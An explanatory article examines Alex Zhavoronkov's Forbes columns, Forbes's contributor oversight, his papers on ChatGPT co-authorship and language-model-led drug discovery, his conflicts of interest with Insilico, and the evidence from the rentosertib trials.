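# Alex Zhavoronkov's Forbes columns on generative AI and large language models

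## The Forbes column and what is publicly known of it

Alex Zhavoronkov is the founder and chief executive of Insilico Medicine, a company that uses artificial intelligence to find and design drugs. He also writes a column on the Forbes website as an outside contributor. The column has covered ageing research, the drug industry and AI, and at least one piece concerns a large language model. An executive who writes about their own industry knows it from the inside but also has something to gain from how readers see it. How reliable such a column is depends partly on the writer and partly on what Forbes checks.

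The account below is based on the columns' titles and dates and on other people's reporting about Forbes, not on the columns' texts. A title shows a column's subject and headline style, but not its argument, its tone, or any interest the writer may have declared in the text.

### From graphics chips to generated molecules

Zhavoronkov comes from Riga, Latvia, took two bachelor's degrees at Queen's University in Canada and then worked in graphics processing. The World Economic Forum's *Alex Zhavoronkov*, a short biography, mentions senior roles at ATI Technologies, a graphics chip maker. Zhavoronkov then moved into biotechnology, with a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University and a doctorate in physics and mathematics from Moscow State University, and founded Insilico in Baltimore in 2014. The company now trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange and has its headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

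Generative AI means models that produce new content, such as text, images or molecular structures, after training on examples. A large language model is a generative model trained on very large amounts of text to continue or respond to it. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is built on such models.

Insilico's early work used an older kind of generative model, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. One generates examples, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Whenever the second succeeds, training adjusts the first, until its output is hard to distinguish from real examples. Researchers had used GANs to make pictures of people who don't exist. In chemistry, the two networks train on known molecules, and the first learns to propose chemically plausible structures that nobody has made. Most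 plausible molecules aren't useful, so developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a proposed molecule scores well on a property they want, such as binding to a particular protein.

Zhavoronkov can claim, based on this work, to have used generative AI well before most people had heard of it. The World Economic Forum's biography dates the pioneering use of GANs and reinforcement learning in drug discovery to 2016. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Alex Zhavoronkov*, credits him with inventing "critical technologies" in generative AI since 2014. The 2014 date looks imprecise, because Ian Goodfellow and colleagues first described GANs only that year. Neither biography is an independent history of the field, but even 2016 is six years before ChatGPT's release.

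The claim to have been early in generative AI also depends on what "generative AI" means. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, a guide to the technology for healthcare, defines it as technology that learns to predict the next word from the words before it. That definition describes a language model and would exclude Insilico's early molecules, because a GAN does not work that way. The definition is too narrow, since the same passage includes images and music among the products, and on the ordinary, wider meaning the claim is fair. But it establishes experience with a different family of models from the one ChatGPT made famous, so it does not imply early work on language models.

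### How Forbes picks, edits and pays its contributors

A Forbes contributor is an outside writer, not a staff reporter, who publishes under their own name on Forbes's site. Lewis DVorkin, then a senior executive at the company, launched the contributor system in 2010. Contributors use the same publishing software as the staff and can post directly to the site. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Big Business* (2023) reported that Forbes had at least 2,000 contributors and a newsroom of about 200, and that hundreds of the contributors were publishing every day.

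Accounts of how Forbes chooses these writers conflict. DVorkin told Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, that editors vetted all of them, looked at their experience and credentials, and turned many away. CJR found that vetting was minimal at the start. In CJR's *Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?* (2018), Josh Steimle, a marketing agency owner who joined in 2013, recalled that his only training was an editor asking him to take the kind of thing he posted on his blog and publish it on Forbes instead. He wrote 164 articles in three years and remembered getting feedback perhaps six times.

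Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication on the news business, criticized Forbes's contributor system in *An incomplete history of Forbes.com as a platform for scams* (2022). *An analysis of what’s wrong with Forbes.com* (Roush, 2022) quotes his description of contributors as "barely vetted, unedited, expected to produce at quantity". According to Benton, a web producer might look harder at a piece if it went viral.

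Forbes did tighten its arrangements for contributors. In 2018 Randall Lane, its chief content officer, promised more resources for recruitment and a yearly review that would cut the bottom 10 percent of contributors. Lane also set up a desk to review their work, though staff told CJR that it was inadequate. In a September 2024 statement carried by Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, the Forbes union still accused management of refusing stronger oversight and said that "unvetted articles" were damaging the company's image. Some of these critics have a stake in the matter. The union's members are reporters whose standing the contributors dilute, and Steimle was selling a course for aspiring contributors when CJR called. Still, Forbes would hardly have needed a review desk if the earlier checks had worked, and nobody outside management seems to think that a contributor's column gets the same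 editing as a staff story.

For the head of a drug company like Zhavoronkov, the pay from Forbes matters less than the exposure. In the early years Forbes paid some contributors by the size of their audience and many nothing at all. In February 2018 it announced that it would pay each of its 1,500 regular contributors at least $250 a month, with more for those who reached traffic targets. About 60 percent of them had been writing for free. Steimle estimated that the first Forbes post eventually led to $3 million in revenue for the agency, and also credited the exposure with speaking invitations and a book deal. Contributor guidelines typically forbid writers to promote their own business, but a byline can promote it even if the article does not.

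Many readers do not notice what kind of byline a Forbes column carries. Lane argued in 2018 that Forbes labels contributors clearly and that readers know the difference. But conference hosts kept introducing Steimle as "a Forbes writer", however often Steimle corrected them. CJR sided with Steimle, judging that a casual reader cannot tell reporters, contributors and paid-for content apart.

### Expertise and the disclosure rule

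Contributors tend to write about what they do for a living. Benton noted that the day job is the source of both their expertise and their conflicts of interest. Forbes cannot easily avoid these conflicts by asking contributors to write about other fields. In July 2018 it deleted a column in which the economist Panos Mourdoukoutas proposed that Amazon should replace public libraries, explaining that the subject was outside his area of expertise. By that standard, a drug-discovery executive should write about drug discovery, and will therefore be writing about partners, rivals and customers.

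*Forbes editor out; report says he took $6M from founder of firm* (Kellman, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Forbes's statement of editorial values, which applies to staff and contributors. The statement forbids them to accept payment or favours from anyone they cover. Even when no money changes hands for an article, they must avoid any real or perceived financial, professional or personal conflict, or else discuss it with an editor. If the editor approves the piece, the conflict must be "explicitly disclosed in the story to readers".

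The second part of the rule is the one that matters for Zhavoronkov, because running a company that works with the subject of an article is already a professional and financial relationship, even if nobody paid for the column. However, Kellman quotes the rule as worded in August 2026, and the AI columns on record date from 2023 and 2024, when Forbes may have phrased it differently.

It is harder to establish how strictly Forbes applies the rule to contributors. In the best-known recent case, Forbes dismissed a top editor. Lane, who had promised better contributors, lost his job in July 2026 over an undisclosed payment from the founder of Shook Research, which compiles rankings of wealth advisers with the magazine. The New York Times put the sum at $6 million, and Lane called it a gift and admitted that it should have been disclosed. *Forbes is exploring options, has hired outside counsel*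 (Roush, 2026) includes the company's statement that no one is above its standards, whatever their title or tenure. So Forbes will act on a serious breach once it has verified one, but it has a poor record of finding breaches among its 2,000 part-time writers. Heather Morgan wrote more than fifty articles as a contributor, some of them touching on cryptocurrency, before Forbes dropped her in a routine review in 2021. Within a year the authorities had arrested her on suspicion of conspiring to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

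None of these cases involves Zhavoronkov, and weak supervision is not evidence that a particular writer abused it. But weak supervision does mean that publication under the Forbes name adds little assurance. If a column on an Insilico partner disclosed the partnership, Zhavoronkov most likely added the disclosure himself.

Two online profiles give some evidence of how Zhavoronkov generally handles disclosure. In *Alex Zhavoronkov*, a profile on the site of the analyst firm Constellation Research, he calls the posts there "strictly personal" and adds that Insilico disclaims responsibility for them. According to *Alex Zhavoronkov, PhD* (2026), an unsigned profile, a similar notice accompanies the Forbes column. Such a disclaimer protects the company by telling readers that Insilico did not approve the article. Forbes's rule requires the story itself to state the writer's connection to the subject,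 so a column could carry the disclaimer and still lack the required disclosure.

### The AI columns on record

The same unsigned profile is the only source for the titles and dates of the AI columns. According to the profile, which dates from April 2026, the column began in 2018 and has more than 200 articles. The profile lists fifteen of them, four of which are evidently about AI.

| Date | Title |
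|---|---|
| 21 June 2023 | "Sanofi Goes All-In On AI" |
| 2 November 2023 | "Will There Be A Nobel Prize For AI?" |
| 8 November 2023 | "Can This Pharma CEO Change The Way Drugs Are Discovered With AI?" |
| 23 April 2024 | "Meta's Release Of Llama 3 Changes Everything" |

The profile deserves some caution. It gives Insilico's stock code as 2257, but the company trades under 3696, the code the Milken Institute gives. It dates one of Insilico's early molecule-generating systems to 2016 in one list and 2017 in another, and it presents one remark as a quotation while noting that it is a paraphrase. The list of columns is probably more reliable. Forbes includes the publication date in an article's web address, and the profile's date for each column matches the full or partial address it gives. Misremembered dates are therefore unlikely, but both sets of dates come from the profile, and no second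 source confirms them.

Even if every entry is right, the list covers only fifteen of more than 200 titles, all from between January 2023 and April 2024, and the compiler picked them as notable. Five concern gatherings of longevity doctors and researchers who study ageing, held in Copenhagen in the late summer of 2023. Two are about how much drug companies get for their research spending, and two are about well-known figures in the longevity movement, Aubrey de Grey and Bryan Johnson. The remaining two are about scientific collaboration with China and a possible drug to replace exercise. These titles are not enough to work out how much of the column Zhavoronkov gave to AI, or whether that share rose after ChatGPT appeared.

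The four AI titles lean towards the drug industry. The profile identifies the chief executive in the third title as the head of Sanofi, a French drug maker and partner of Insilico, so half of the AI columns on record concern one company. The Nobel title is a question about AI in general that was still open at the time. The prize committees answered it eleven months later, when they gave the 2024 physics prize for work on neural networks and half of the chemistry prize for predicting protein structures with AI. Only the last title names a large language model, Meta's Llama 3. Meta let outsiders download the model and run it on their own machines, which might well matter to a drug-discovery firm, but it is unclear from the title whether that was Zhavoronkov's point.

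The headlines are typical of a business site. Two are questions and two are sweeping announcements, one containing "All-In" and the other "Changes Everything." The headlines alone don't show whether the columns are enthusiastic, because a question can be answered either way and a careful article can have a sweeping headline.

It is also unclear how active the column still is. The profile describes Zhavoronkov as a current contributor but lists nothing after April 2024. Brooker (2025), in *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers*, reported that in December 2025 Forbes ended the contracts of what appear to have been dozens of contributors and told the others that it expected at least two articles a month. Zhavoronkov's reported total averages about two a month over eight years, close to that minimum. Forbes said that articles by the writers it had dropped would stay on the site, so old columns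 there do not show whether Zhavoronkov is still writing new ones.

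## What Zhavoronkov says about language models outside Forbes

Zhavoronkov has also written about language models in scientific journals. These papers are good evidence of what he thinks the technology can do, though he may argue differently in a column for business readers. In one from December 2022, ChatGPT writes an essay about a drug, and in another from February 2026, a language model manages the discovery of a drug.

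### ChatGPT on rapamycin and Pascal's wager

Rapamycin suppresses the immune system, and doctors prescribe it to prevent rejection of transplanted organs. It also lengthens the lives of mice, and some people take it in the hope of ageing more slowly. In *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager*, Zhavoronkov (2022) asked ChatGPT to use Pascal's argument for believing in God to write "an exhaustive research perspective" on why taking the drug might be better than not taking it. The paper came out on 21 December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. He wrote a short introduction and a three-sentence discussion, and the model wrote the essay in between.

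Pascal's wager is an argument about acting without knowing the odds. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward, and if not, the believer loses little. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs any finite loss, so it doesn't matter how likely God is to exist.

The argument fails because a drug's benefit is finite. Let *p* be the chance that rapamycin extends a person's life, *B* the extra life if it does, and *C* the expected harm from side effects. Taking the drug is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than *C*. If the gain would be five years and the harm is equivalent to losing six months, *p* has to be above 10 percent. Someone deciding whether to take rapamycin therefore needs evidence about the odds, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

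ChatGPT's essay missed this difficulty. It stated that the potential rewards of rapamycin are significant and the drawbacks minimal, then, after listing infections, high cholesterol and a raised risk of diabetes, stated the opposite. It did not reconcile the two claims and advised the reader to consult a healthcare provider. Zhavoronkov was still satisfied. In each of the three sentences of his discussion, he credits the model with doing something "correctly".

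*ChatGPT and large language models in academia*, an outside assessment from 2023 of how researchers might use the technology, also praised the rapamycin essay for its logical introduction and balanced discussion. The discussion gave both sides, although the prompt had asked for only one. The same assessment advised researchers against using ChatGPT for an overview of a field, because it often presents false information as true. In the rapamycin essay, however, most of the individual statements about the drug are reasonable. Its fault is that they don't form an argument.

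Later research has not supplied the missing odds. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) describes rapamycin as the most reproducible drug for slowing ageing in laboratory research. There is much less evidence in humans. According to *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, a related drug improved older people's response to flu vaccination in a randomized study. But in another small study, people aged 70 to 95 who took rapamycin for eight weeks lost weight and showed no significant improvement on various metabolic measures. A survey of 333 users found that they felt better, but they all knew what they were taking. Zhavoronkov warned readers not to treat the paper as a reason to take rapamycin off label, and the warning was sensible given this evidence.

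### Whether ChatGPT could be an author

The paper's byline attracted more attention than its argument. By Zhavoronkov's account, he asked ChatGPT whether it should be a co-author, and it gave several reasons why it should not. He credited it anyway, because it had written most of the article and he wanted to set a precedent. He also contacted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had no objection. ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence, since a chatbot can often give reasons for either side of a question, and the journal editors who took up the issue had better arguments.

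Their case was about responsibility. The *Journal of Global Health* adopted a rule from the World Association of Medical Editors that chatbots cannot be authors, and Marušić (2023) explained why in *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts*. An author has to approve the final version and take responsibility for the work, and a chatbot can do neither. It also cannot understand or legally sign a conflict of interest statement. The rapamycin paper, for example, declared no conflicts of interest, although one of its authors was a commercial product whose maker stood to gain from a demonstration of its abilities.

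Zhavoronkov looked at how much of the text the model had produced, while the editors asked who would answer for any errors. The editors' test is better for a medical journal because a reader who finds an error needs someone to raise it with.

Publishers quickly ruled out AI authors. Hufton (2023), in *No artificial intelligence authors, for now*, reported that Elsevier had barred AI tools from authorship in February 2023, after several papers listed ChatGPT as an author. By November 2023, the *Science* journals still barred AI authors but allowed AI writing tools if authors declared the version and the prompt, according to slides from AAAS, their publisher. The ban has lasted in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing*, a 2026 policy review covering the field in which the rapamycin paper appeared, notes that the main committee of medical journal editors reserves authorship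 for people who can take full responsibility.

The precedent did not catch on in medical publishing. *ChatGPT in medicine*, a 2024 review, pointed to the lack of further papers crediting ChatGPT as a co-author. Some editors have since objected to the way the paper was written as well as to its byline. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review* (2026) reports that 53 editors of anaesthesia and pain journals, or their delegates, agreed after three rounds of consultation that a language model must not generate a whole manuscript, even if the authors disclose it.

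Zhavoronkov disclosed more than the rules required. He printed his full prompt and marked which words were the model's, so readers can judge both. Some researchers now want journals to require this of everyone. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (2026), written by journal editors, agrees that people taking credit for a machine's work is a concern, but opposes making authors hand over every prompt. Whichever side is right, Zhavoronkov deserves credit for showing readers which words were his and which were the model's.

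### From writing an essay to running a laboratory

*From Prompt to Drug* (Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi, 2026) proposes a much larger role for language models. The article, published in *ACS Central Science*, reviews other people's work and sets out a plan but reports no new experiment. One of Zhavoronkov's co-authors works for Eli Lilly, a drug maker that has a deal with Insilico. Insilico Medicine (2026) promoted the article as a "landmark perspective".

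Their argument starts with the complaint that chemists' work is spread across too many programs. A chemist who finds a promising compound will want to test its close relatives. The chemist uses one program to search the catalogues for them, several more to rank the results, and another to place the order. If nobody sells a compound, the chemist needs yet another program to plan how to make it. The chemist then requests the tests in one system and analyses the results in another. Few scientists can use all these tools, so the work keeps stopping while they wait for a colleague. AI already helps with most of the steps, but Zhavoronkov and colleagues expect a larger gain from connecting them.

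The language model joins them. It can take an instruction in plain language, divide it into tasks, run other programs and change the plan when results come back. Their example is a request to design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The central model draws up a research plan and assigns parts of it to specialized AI agents. Biology agents search the literature and run automated experiments to find a protein worth targeting. Chemistry agents design molecules to act on that protein and check whether a laboratory could make them and how the body would process them. Robots then make and test the best candidates, and the results go back to the models for another round. Other models suggest which patients to recruit and how to design the clinical trial. Throughout the process, the central model also tracks competing drugs to avoid developing one that won't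 sell.

Zhavoronkov and colleagues do not trust language models to do the chemistry alone. These models usually read a molecule as a line of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. Breaking that line into pieces can lose information about how the atoms are arranged in space, which strongly influences a drug's effect. The models also struggle to propose molecules unlike those in their training data, and they sometimes invent facts. When Zhavoronkov and colleagues did their own exploratory work, AI tools proposed structures that chemists could not make or that conflicted with what was already known about similar compounds, and experts had to filter them out. This account is more believable because executives don't often volunteer problems with a technology their company sells.

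Their remedy is to let the language model plan and have physics-based simulations check the molecules. They give rentosertib, Insilico's drug candidate for the same lung disease, as an example of combining methods, because its design used a range of two- and three-dimensional models of molecular structure. Rentosertib is therefore some evidence that AI can help choose a target and design a molecule, but people ran that programme, so it is little evidence about whether a language model can run the whole process.

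Joining the steps also lets a mistake in an early one spread to the rest. If a programme has five steps, each right nine times out of ten, and nothing catches the errors, the whole chain comes out right only about 59 percent of the time. Zhavoronkov and colleagues suggest having several agents vote, passing on a measure of confidence with each result, and going back a step when results conflict. They also want people to check the highest-stakes decisions. They borrow most of these methods from other fields and don't test them on a drug programme.

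Insilico is also trying to improve language models. In a company announcement, Zhavoronkov calls Insilico the first in the industry to offer an "AI Gym" for general-purpose language models, which gives existing models further training in scientific tasks. One product, which Insilico developed with the company Liquid AI, is a fairly small model that works out how to make a given molecule (Insilico Medicine, 2026). This fits the article's view that general models are poor at chemistry, and it means that Insilico sells a remedy for the weakness its chief executive describes.

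### What "pharmaceutical superintelligence" means

The article's subtitle is "Toward Pharmaceutical Superintelligence", but the authors never formally define the term. They use it once in the body, for the workflow they have just described, in which a system turns a plain request into a tested drug candidate ready for clinical trials, along with a plan for the trials. They expect to build this system by training a single, very capable model on the output of today's specialized ones. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Theirs would be confined to drug development and would still depend on laboratory experiments and trials in patients.

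Publicity for the idea has made bolder claims. *Insilico Medicine CEO Outlines Path to Pharmaceutical Superintelligence Through AI-Driven Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a platform that could design "perfect drugs for any disease without human experimentation", and credits Zhavoronkov with popularizing the concept. The wording is the outlet's and may not be his. The journal article does not support the word "perfect" and states that AI has not replaced clinical trials.

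Even the modest version is some way off, although the article is inconsistent about how far. Its body is a better guide to the state of the field than its conclusion, where Zhavoronkov and colleagues call the full pipeline "no longer a distant aspiration" and its basic components "already operational". Earlier they write that AI agents have reached only the lowest level of autonomous biomedical research. That rating rests on a 2024 review and may well understate what agents can do now. Better language models will not remove the physical limits so easily. Automated chemistry systems small enough for a laboratory cannot yet handle many ordinary procedures, such as reactions that air or moisture would spoil, and they make small molecules far more readily than complex biological drugs. No one has shown, except in the developers' own tests, that the models for predicting trial results can guide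 the design of a real trial.

Others in the industry also see laboratory work and clinical trials as the hard part of drug development. Fortune (2026) quotes Max Jaderberg, president of the rival AI drug company Isomorphic Labs, calling real laboratory work "humbling". Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at the drug maker Novartis, told the magazine that AI might eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline but could not remove the need for safety trials in people. Both work for companies that are investing in AI, so they have little reason to play it down.

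According to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, a 2026 report, a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and about 86 percent of candidates never reach approval. Of those that reach Phase 2, which usually gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, 70 percent go no further. Some AI-designed drugs have also failed in Phase 2, and regulators had not yet approved any drug discovered by AI. Saving five years would be a great achievement, but most candidates from a faster pipeline will still fail, only sooner, unless it also chooses better targets, and only trials can show whether it does.

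### Oversight and risk

Zhavoronkov and colleagues want people to do as little of the work as possible, because people make mistakes, have biases and cause delays. They propose humanoid robots to operate laboratory equipment designed for human hands. Yet they write that removing human oversight entirely is neither advisable nor feasible under current conditions. At least for now, they want people to be able to pause, change or veto the system's decisions, especially where patients are involved. These aims conflict to some extent, because a person who checks a decision properly slows the system down. They don't say how many checks a pipeline could include before it lost much of its advantage.

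As further practical safeguards, they propose that the system record the data, software and reasoning behind each decision so that others can audit it. Each step should be validated separately before any product of the whole pipeline reaches a patient. Developers should work closely with regulators, protect patients' data and watch for bias in the populations their models learn from. They also accept that accountability and legal responsibility "cannot themselves be transferred to AI systems". Three years earlier, journal editors had given much the same reason for refusing to list ChatGPT as an author, and this article lists only its three human authors.

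These safeguards all address mistakes a system makes while trying to do what its owners want. The article does not discuss someone using such a system to design a poison or a chemical weapon, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. The first omission is more serious, because Zhavoronkov and colleagues propose connecting plain-language requests to machines that make chemicals. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls for putting safeguards ahead of autonomy, whereas Zhavoronkov and colleagues take autonomy as the goal and treat safeguards as conditions for reaching it.

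## How the columns' subjects meet Insilico's business

Insilico has a commercial interest in much of what Zhavoronkov's column covers, but that does not by itself mean that he conceals the interest or uses the column to sell something. If an executive writes about a drug maker that is also a customer, the contract creates a conflict of interest, whatever the executive thinks of the customer. The executive can disclose the conflict by telling readers about the contract, but steering them towards the executive's own software is still promotion. Titles and dates can reveal a conflict but rarely show promotion.

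### Where the subjects overlap

The clearest business overlap is with Sanofi. According to *Alex Zhavoronkov, PhD*, the profile that lists the columns, Sanofi and Insilico made an agreement in November 2022 for six drug targets, with up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments. The two Sanofi columns followed seven and twelve months later. In an interview with Trends MENA, Zhavoronkov called Sanofi the most notable of Insilico's software collaborations and said that it "was announced as a $1.2 billion deal".

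The announced value of a drug deal includes milestone payments, which the drug maker owes only if the work reaches agreed stages. Eli Lilly's 2026 agreement with Insilico was worth up to $2.75 billion. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026), Lilly paid $115 million of that up front, about 4 percent. If Sanofi's contract was similar, most of the money was still uncertain when the columns appeared, and Insilico had good reason to keep Sanofi's goodwill.

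Zhavoronkov has an even closer connection to the Copenhagen meetings, the subject of five of the fifteen listed columns. He writes on his Constellation Research page that he founded, co-chairs and personally sponsors the Aging Research and Drug Discovery conference, which four of the five titles name. Daily reports on a conference publicize it whatever their tone, so here the titles come close to showing promotion. The conference is a non-profit, and an organizer is well placed to report on it. But it also brings him together with drug makers that might become customers, and one title names Eli Lilly, which later became a customer.

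The January 2024 column about losing fat and gaining muscle without exercise could involve a more serious conflict. The profile lists its subjects as GLP-1 drugs, the class used in the new weight-loss injections, and TNIK, the protein that rentosertib blocks. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the rentosertib research, cites work linking TNIK to obesity and calls the protein an ideal target for extending the drug to other diseases. Insilico was enrolling patients in a rentosertib trial when the column appeared, and favourable coverage of a target helps the company whose drug acts on it. But the subject label comes from the profile's compiler, and the column's title does not mention TNIK.

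The January 2023 column urging collaboration with China is a weaker case, because many scientists with no company to protect also favour such collaboration. Still, Insilico began enrolling patients at Chinese hospitals five months later, so restrictions on joint research could have hurt it directly.

Two columns from August and September 2023 discuss the poor returns large drug companies get on their own research. Insilico sells those companies software and drug candidates, and Zhavoronkov told Trends MENA that ten of the top twenty used its software. An executive persuaded that in-house research is inefficient has more reason to buy from outside. Insilico stands to gain from the columns' general argument, so disclosing one partnership would not resolve this conflict of interest.

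### What the disclaimer settles

Zhavoronkov's statement on the Constellation Research site describes the posts there as "not reflective of positions or policies of Insilico Medicine". This disclaimer distances the company from his opinions but does not separate his interests from the company's. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的非鸦片类止痛候选药物ISM9528探索性试验首例人体给药* (2026), a Chinese-language stock exchange announcement, lists him as chairman, chief executive and chief business officer, so few people have more influence over the company's positions.

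The same page also advertises the company. Below the disclaimer, Zhavoronkov describes Insilico's "industrial-strength" software and notes that other companies can license it.

There is still a good case for insiders writing columns, because someone who runs drug trials knows where they go wrong and can correct claims that a general reporter might repeat. Zhavoronkov sometimes does this against his own interest, since a company that hopes to treat ageing would find it easier to encourage such claims. He told Fortune (2024) that no drug had been proven to lengthen human life, and Negrin Ochoa (2026), in the Wall Street Journal story *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, quotes him calling the idea that AI will soon double lifespans "absolute nonsense".

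But scepticism can also help Insilico sell its services. In January 2026 Zhavoronkov told Fortune (2026) that general-purpose models "fail miserably" at scientific tasks and called their results "complete garbage". The criticism may well have been fair at the time, but Insilico had just launched the AI Gym, its training service for such models. An insider's column is most useful where the writer explains how the work is done or admits something inconvenient. The writer's judgements of partners and rivals need independent support, even when they are sincere.

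### How much time AI saves

Insilico's main selling point is that generative AI produces better drugs faster. The evidence for speed is stronger than the evidence for quality, at least for the early stages. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's paper on the discovery of rentosertib, reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to nominating a preclinical candidate, a molecule judged ready for the studies that precede human trials. Insilico's account of the research reports an average of 13 months across its programmes, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That would save 57 to 73 percent of the time, close to the 50 to 70 percent Zhavoronkov claimed in 2024. He also claimed a 90 percent cut in costs.

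The time Insilico appears to save depends heavily on the industry average used. UAE Preferred's *Insilico Medicine Develops Second AI-Backed Pharmaceutical in UAE*, an article on a site promoting the Emirates, reports that Insilico discovered a painkiller in one year against an average of 4.5 years. Against an average of 2.5 years, the saving falls from 78 to 60 percent. An average time to nomination also leaves out projects that never reach nomination, unless the company counts them another way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening*, a review, warns that the 18-month figure and an estimated cost of $150,000 for rentosertib are self-reported and should be treated with caution.

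Even if the figures are right, they cover only a small part of the process. Zhavoronkov told Fortune (2024) that developing a drug from scratch and bringing it to market takes about 12 to 20 years. Finding a candidate in 18 months instead of 2.5 to 4 years saves 1 to 2.5 years, at most about a fifth of the total. Rentosertib's last phase 2a patient finished in August 2024 and the first phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026, a gap longer than the whole discovery stage.

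### What the rentosertib trial found

Clinical trials have to settle whether AI makes better drugs, and rentosertib has gone furthest in them. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), including Zhavoronkov, reported a 12-week phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned 18 patients each to 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day, and 17 to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs for the disease.

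The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Between 72 and 83 percent of patients in the drug groups had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. Xu and colleagues concluded that the drug was safe and well tolerated. In *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, Buntz (2025) pointed out less reassuring details from the same paper. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of whom were also taking nintedanib. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67 percent) on the highest dose completed the course, compared with 88 percent on placebo. That makes "well tolerated" a generous description, especially as people with this disease would probably need to take the drug for much longer.

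The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the highest-dose group (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6 ml). Standard drugs slow the loss of lung capacity but do not restore it, so even a modest gain would matter to patients if it lasted.

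The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, but the uncertainty is large. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a 95 percent range of about −10 to +250 ml, which just includes no effect. Adjusting for patients' starting values could change this range somewhat. The review that questioned the speed figures calls the 98.4 ml a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but 98.4 ml is the change from the patients' own starting point.

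One patient can also easily shift the average in a group this small. Insilico describes a placebo patient whose lung capacity differed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, an error of 600 ml in one patient moves the average by about 35 ml. The company sensibly reran the analysis without that patient and a similar one in a drug group. The gain of 187.8 ml that Buntz reports in patients taking no standard drug comes from only part of these small groups, so it deserves even less weight.

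Rentosertib's 12-week trial was short for a disease that progresses over years. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports that the higher dose of another drug for scarring lung diseases held back the decline in lung capacity until week 10. By week 26, patients on that dose had lost more lung capacity than the control group. Rentosertib may not follow the same course, but its trial ended too early to detect such a reversal.

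Settling the matter would take a much larger trial. A trial of nerandomilast, another drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, enrolled 1,177 patients and measured lung capacity after 52 weeks. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* analyses its 196 American patients, nearly three times as many as in the whole rentosertib trial. Patients on the higher dose lost 131.7 ml less than those on placebo, with a confidence interval of 33.8 to 229.6 ml. The interval excludes zero, but the estimate is imprecise even with that many patients.

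Insilico announced a larger, phase 3 trial in July (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and said in September that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, the trial lasts 52 weeks and takes place in China, so full results cannot arrive before late 2027. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the phase 2a investigators wanted longer trials in a more varied group of patients from around the world. The phase 3 trial is longer but does not include such a group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a separate American phase 2a trial that could broaden the range of patients studied, but it is also small, with 60 patients planned.

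A good phase 3 result would show that rentosertib works, but not that AI-designed drugs are better than others, because the trial does not compare the two. Buntz cites earlier analyses in which AI-originated drugs passed phase 2 at about the same rate as conventional ones, roughly 40 percent. The evidence does not yet fully support Zhavoronkov's statement to Drug Discovery News that rentosertib illustrates AI's potential to generate compounds with "real clinical benefits."

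### Ageing clocks and a trial with one volunteer

Two further claims from 2026 rest on less evidence. The first is that rentosertib may reverse ageing. In a *Nature Biotechnology* study, researchers applied six proteomic ageing clocks to patients treated with rentosertib. These programs estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the body. All six indicated a drop in biological age, and Zhavoronkov, a co-author, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest was six years.

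Agreement among the six clocks is weaker evidence than agreement among six trials would be, because all the clocks estimated the age of patients from one small trial. The drug also changed the levels of proteins involved in inflammation and scarring. If a clock relies on such proteins, treating the lung disease could lower its reading without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. Zhavoronkov was properly cautious, saying it would take a decade to prove an anti-ageing effect even if regulators approved the drug. Insilico Medicine was less cautious, claiming in the headline of its Chinese-language release *英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* (2026) that the six clocks unanimously confirmed a reversal of biological age.

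The second claim is about the painkiller, ISM9528, which Insilico hopes will replace opioids. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi lab advances AI search for non-opioid painkillers* (2026) reports Zhavoronkov's view that the drug could do for pain what GLP-1 drugs have done for obesity. Drug Target Review's *Insilico Medicine nominates ISM9528 non-opioid chronic pain candidate using AI* reports that it worked better than morphine in some preclinical models.

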